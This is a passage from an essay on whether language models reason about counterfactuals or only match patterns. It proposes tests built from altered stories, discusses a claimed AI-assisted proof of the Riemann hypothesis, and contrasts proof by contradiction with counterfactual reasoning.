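Leading models would surely get these four examples right, so a useful test would need longer and less obvious stories, written after the models' training. The prompts should say that everything before the changed event stays as it was. Otherwise, a model could reasonably infer that the lever stayed still because the timer had failed, in which case the bell would not have rung. The stories in the two rows should otherwise be equally difficult. If a model then scored close to 1 and 0 across thousands of these stories, the pattern-matching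 hypothesis would be false for that model on that kind of question.

Researchers could also test how much correction a system needs when one mechanism changes, a difference Pearl has suggested. 网易's *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl* (2026), a Chinese article about the Peterman interview, describes his example of a system that diagnoses faults in cars. Suppose a new model of car has one part in a different place. A system that represents how the parts affect one another needs only a small correction, but a system that stores correlations may need many. Likewise, a language model that represents causes should be able to accept one changed mechanism without changing its answers to unrelated questions. Yamin and colleagues' question about the Eiffel Tower after New York moves to Canada is a simple test of this kind, and the small models they fine-tuned on such premises failed it.

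The result may depend on how hard the question is, as it did when McCoy and colleagues gave o1 common and rare versions of the same tasks. The pattern-matching hypothesis could be false for a model's answers about short stories but partly true for its answers about long ones.

### What does AI mathematics add?

In December 2025, Floridi and colleagues wrote that a language model "proves nothing" and does not follow rules of inference or logic. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. No earlier text contained a proof, though a model could easily have learned to repeat that the conjecture was probably true, because many mathematicians believed it. AI's part in finding the proof, and its solutions to other open problems in 2026, refute the general claim that models only repeat frequent text.

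Floridi and colleagues could reply that the models still produced their proofs by predicting one word after another, but that doesn't tell us what the models compute to choose each word. They could also say that the models combined techniques from earlier papers. Human mathematicians do this too, and finding a combination that works is a large part of solving the problem.

Mathematics sometimes involves reasoning from false premises. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, we suppose that it is one and derive a contradiction. A model that can follow such a proof can reason strictly from a supposition that contradicts what it learned in training.

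However, proofs of this kind leave out the part of counterfactual reasoning that models have done poorly on. A proof by contradiction keeps all the other axioms and theorems and shows that they can't all be true if the supposition is. In a story, the reasoner has to avoid a contradiction by giving up some facts and keeping others. To imagine Pierre as a werewolf, the reasoner has to drop his cape but keep his love of Halloween, and can't derive that choice from a list of axioms. The textbook rule that any conditional with a false "if" clause is true causes no problems in a proof, but it would make every counterfactual about Pierre true.

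Mathematics is also easier to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, so developers can reward correct proofs in training, and a system can make thousands of attempts and discard those that fail. No comparable program exists for deciding whether a surgeon's patient should still have a broken leg, and CoBe's judge and human raters often disagreed about such questions.

Success in mathematics makes it less likely that today's models lack the general capacity for long, careful inference. But they might still reason in the wrong direction, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it changed the carbon content of the steel to explain why the alloy had not fractured. The three leading models in CoBe date from the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Researchers will have to test the newer models on changed stories to find out whether they can keep them consistent.
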